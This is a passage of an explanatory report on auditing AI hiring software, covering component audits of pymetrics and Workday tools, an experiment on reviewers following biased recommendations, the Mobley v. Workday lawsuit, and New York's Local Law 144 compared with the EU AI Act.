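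Bommasani and colleagues suggest that relying on one vendor causes this pattern. They support this with a reanalysis of Kline and colleagues' data, in which different employers' rejections of the same fictitious applicant were close to independent. I don't find this comparison convincing. The fictitious applicants were about equally qualified, but real applicants differ, so employers with entirely separate methods would often reject the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

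Without a measure of quality, the records also can't show whether the models turned down people who would have done the job well, or whether another model could have served the employers equally well with smaller racial gaps. Fictitious profiles can't show this either, but unlike the records, they can show which part of an application changes the score.

### Auditing a game or a video

Changing the name would tell an auditor nothing about pymetrics, because its models, like a lender's race-blind model, never receive that information.

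An auditor could recruit matched pairs of people to play the games, but this has the same problems as the old audits with actors. Two people who match on age and education still differ in reaction time and appetite for risk, which the games measure. One person can't play as both applicants, because practice would improve the second attempt.

With the vendor's help, the auditor could edit the recorded play instead. The models always give the same play the same score, which let Bommasani and colleagues have pymetrics score 939 past applicants with 495 models. (At least 52 models recommended each applicant.) An auditor could add a tenth of a second to each reaction time, rerun the models and measure the change in recommendations. Multiplying that change by the difference between two groups' reaction times, in tenths of a second, would estimate how much reaction time contributes to the gap in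 their recommendation rates, as with the lender's postcodes. The edits would have to stay within the range of real play, so that the models score applicants who could exist.

Video is harder to audit because a recording conveys face, voice, accent, wording and background at once. Replacing the face means generating new footage, and flaws in that footage may affect the score. If the tool scores only a transcript, the auditor can edit the text, much as Gaebler and colleagues did with their interview transcripts.

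### From a score to an interview

Even when an auditor can measure the effect on a score, several steps separate the score from what happens to the applicant.

The software first has to read the application. Workday, a large American vendor of personnel software, has a feature called Candidate Skills Match that extracts skills from the job posting and the applicant's CV and compares them. According to the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), the feature rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or reports "pending" or "unable to score". An audit that pastes clean text into a model does not test how well the software reads applications. Rhea and colleagues (2022) tested two commercial tools that predict personality from CVs, and one often gave different results for the PDF and plain-text versions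 of the same CV.

Employers also configure the tools. Workday's customers can switch Candidate Skills Match off, or leave it on and ignore it. Pymetrics's clients choose which employees the model learns from. Some clients see two categories of applicant, others see red, yellow and green, and others see five tiers. A small difference in score changes what the client sees only if it moves an applicant into a different category.

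Then a recruiter may look at the recommendation. Suppose a recruiter interviews a share r₁ of recommended applicants and a share r₀ of the others, and pays no attention to group. Then

gap in interviews = (r₁ − r₀) × gap in recommendations

If the recruiter interviews 60% of the applicants the hypothetical screener advances and 20% of the rest, the 15-point gap shrinks to 0.4 × 15 = 6 points. Group A's interview rate is 41.6% and group B's is 35.6%, a ratio of 0.86, which passes the four-fifths rule. If the recruiter interviews only applicants the screener advances, the ratio stays at 0.72. Even an employer whose final interview rates pass may be liable, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result doesn't excuse a test that screens out one group along the way.

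### How far reviewers follow a biased recommendation

Many companies rely on human reviewers to correct a biased tool. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether reviewers do this. In the study, 528 online participants chose candidates for 16 occupations, half high-status and half low-status. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with similar qualifications, and the fifth was plainly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention.

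Participants first chose without help, then with recommendations they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had set the recommendations. The table shows how often participants picked more white than non-white candidates.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% | 54% |
| Favour white candidates about three times in four | 75% | 70% |
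| Always favour white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Favour non-white candidates about three times in four | 25% | 23% |
| Always favour non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

With moderate bias, the participants' choices matched the recommendations almost exactly. With extreme bias they held back a little.

Participants had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, so the 90% means that white candidates got an interview about 95% of the time and non-white candidates about 55%. In the formula above, r₁ − r₀ is therefore about 0.4. The largest difference the design allowed was 0.5, because at least one of the two candidates without a recommendation always got an interview.

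The experiment probably exaggerates how closely a professional recruiter would follow the software. The candidates were about equally good, so following the recommendation didn't mean choosing a worse one. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and none had to work with the person they chose. Wilson and colleagues also discarded 15% of the rounds because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate. On the other hand, a recruiter with 2,400 applications has far less than a minute for each, and might rely on the software more as a result.

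The moderate level of bias came from models that rank CVs by their similarity to a job description. Most of the newer chatbots in name audits slightly favour Black applicants, so the table can't be used to predict which group a current system would harm. But it suggests reviewers would pass on much of the bias, whichever group it favours.

### Access for outside auditors

Researchers can test a live hiring system without permission by applying for jobs, as Kline and colleagues did. They see the employer's reply but not the software's score, so they can't tell whether the software or the recruiter caused a gap between groups.

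Researchers usually need the vendor's cooperation to see the scores. Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its data under an agreement that protected trade secrets but didn't let the company edit or veto the findings. Access ended on 31 December 2025. The researchers worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they recommend that legislators consider requiring access, as the European Union already does for very large online platforms.

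Published paired tests of commercial hiring tools are rare. Hoffmann and colleagues tested a model in use, but it was the one used by their own company, Malt. Rhea and colleagues ran their tests as outsiders, but they changed things like the file format rather than a protected attribute.

A lawsuit may force only limited disclosure. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiffs asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests and for its customers' applicant data. A magistrate judge refused both requests on 29 May 2026, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Attorney–client privilege covered the test results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests to give legal advice. The applicant data belonged to the customers, and Workday had no right to demand it, although some customers had told the plaintiffs to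 ask Workday. The judge did, however, order Workday to hand over its own reports to the government on workforce demographics.

Lawyers at a firm that advises employers wrote that summary, and they recommend running bias tests under the direction of counsel to keep the results confidential. If companies follow this advice, outsiders will see even fewer of these tests.

### The lawsuit against Workday

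Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and never got one. Some rejections came within hours, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. His CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have served as a proxy for race.

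Judge Rita Lin rejected the claims that Workday had intended to discriminate and let the disparate impact claims continue. In May 2025 she allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective action on age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. The complaint also alleges that Workday's software incorporates pymetrics. Workday's lawyers replied that the feature in question only connects customers to other companies' tools.

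Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that on 22 June 2026 Lin decided which claims could go forward. She allowed claims under California law, including those from people who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She also allowed Jill Hughes's disability claim, which alleges that the software can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. She dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim and a claim that Workday is liable as an employer for screening its own job applicants, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

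In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. The hearing on both motions is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software disadvantages anyone.

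Workday mainly argues that employers make the decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The case concerns three features that two companies built, and each customer decides whether to use them. Workday says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000 people.

It also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features make no difference, because most applications would end in rejection or silence with or without the software. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's software handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made about 27 million offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications.

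Mobley's record isn't strong evidence by itself either. If the decisions were independent, about one in 2,700 applicants with the average chance of an offer would get none from 100 applications. With a 3% chance per application, one in 21 would get none.

### What a component effect could prove in court

The plaintiffs have to show a significant disparate impact on a protected group, identify the specific practice responsible, and show that the practice caused the impact. A component audit would be most useful for showing causation.

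An auditor with access to Candidate Skills Match could test Hughes's claim by submitting thousands of CVs, each with and without an eight-month gap for medical leave, and comparing the grades. If the gap lowered the grade, the plaintiffs would have direct evidence that the software reacts to a sign of illness, without needing real applicants' medical records.

That alone wouldn't establish a disparate impact. Suppose 50% of applicants without a career gap get a grade of "good" or better, and a gap lowers that rate by 10 points. If 30% of disabled applicants and 10% of others have a gap, the two groups' rates are 47% and 49%, a ratio of 0.96. The effect on people with gaps is substantial, but the difference between the groups is only 2 points. To estimate that difference, the plaintiffs would need to know how common gaps are among the real applicants, and the court wouldn't make Workday produce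 that data.

According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages, and also declined to give an opinion on causation. An auditor could create applicants of known age by changing the graduation years and employment dates on a résumé. If the grades changed, that would support the claim that the software itself disadvantages older applicants. If they didn't, that would show only that the software ignores dates. Older applicants might still do worse because they list older programs or describe the same skill in words that the posting doesn't use, so the auditor would have to test those differences too.

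Morehouse is a simpler case. The auditor could replace it with a college of similar standing whose students are mostly white. A feature that compares only skills should return the same grade, and Workday would struggle to explain a different one.

Any such result would apply only to the version of the software the auditor tested. The proposed classes cover six years of applications at hundreds of employers, so the plaintiffs would have to show that earlier versions worked the same way. They would also need evidence that employers acted on the grades. When Lin allowed the age collective, she reasoned that the software's overall effect on older applicants was a common question, however much weight each employer gave the software. Workday is now asking her to reconsider that with more evidence.

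### Local Law 144 and the EU AI Act

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates automated hiring tools directly, while the European Union's AI Act covers them as one of several "high-risk" uses of AI.

| | Local Law 144 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Employers and employment agencies | Companies that supply the system and employers that use it |
| Main duties | An independent bias audit within the year before use, a public summary, and notice to candidates | Risk management, checks of the data for bias, documentation, record-keeping and human oversight |
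| Measure of discrimination | Impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two | None specified |
| Largest gap allowed | None specified | None specified |
| Start | City enforcement began in July 2023 | Originally 2 August 2026 for hiring systems |

Bommasani and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the date Europe's high-risk duties take effect, but that date may no longer hold because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties to December 2027 at the latest.

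Neither law requires a paired test. New York's audit uses the same ratio as the four-fifths rule but has no pass mark, and it leaves out age and disability, which are central to the Workday case. It normally uses records of real applicants, but employers can rely on test data when there are too few records, and that data could include fictitious profiles.

The city's guidance also lets a vendor pool data from several employers. A pooled audit of pymetrics would have reported a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and missed every position with adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues recommend calculating the ratio for each position, as federal guidelines already do.

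Enforcement in New York has been weak. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law or exempt. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). A state audit criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025. Mills also reports that Connecticut has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

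The European law relies more on people inside the company. It requires employers to assign trained staff to oversee a high-risk system, and suppliers to design it so that those staff can stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Awareness may not be enough, because in Wilson and colleagues' experiment even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates for high-status jobs when the recommendations always favoured non-white candidates.
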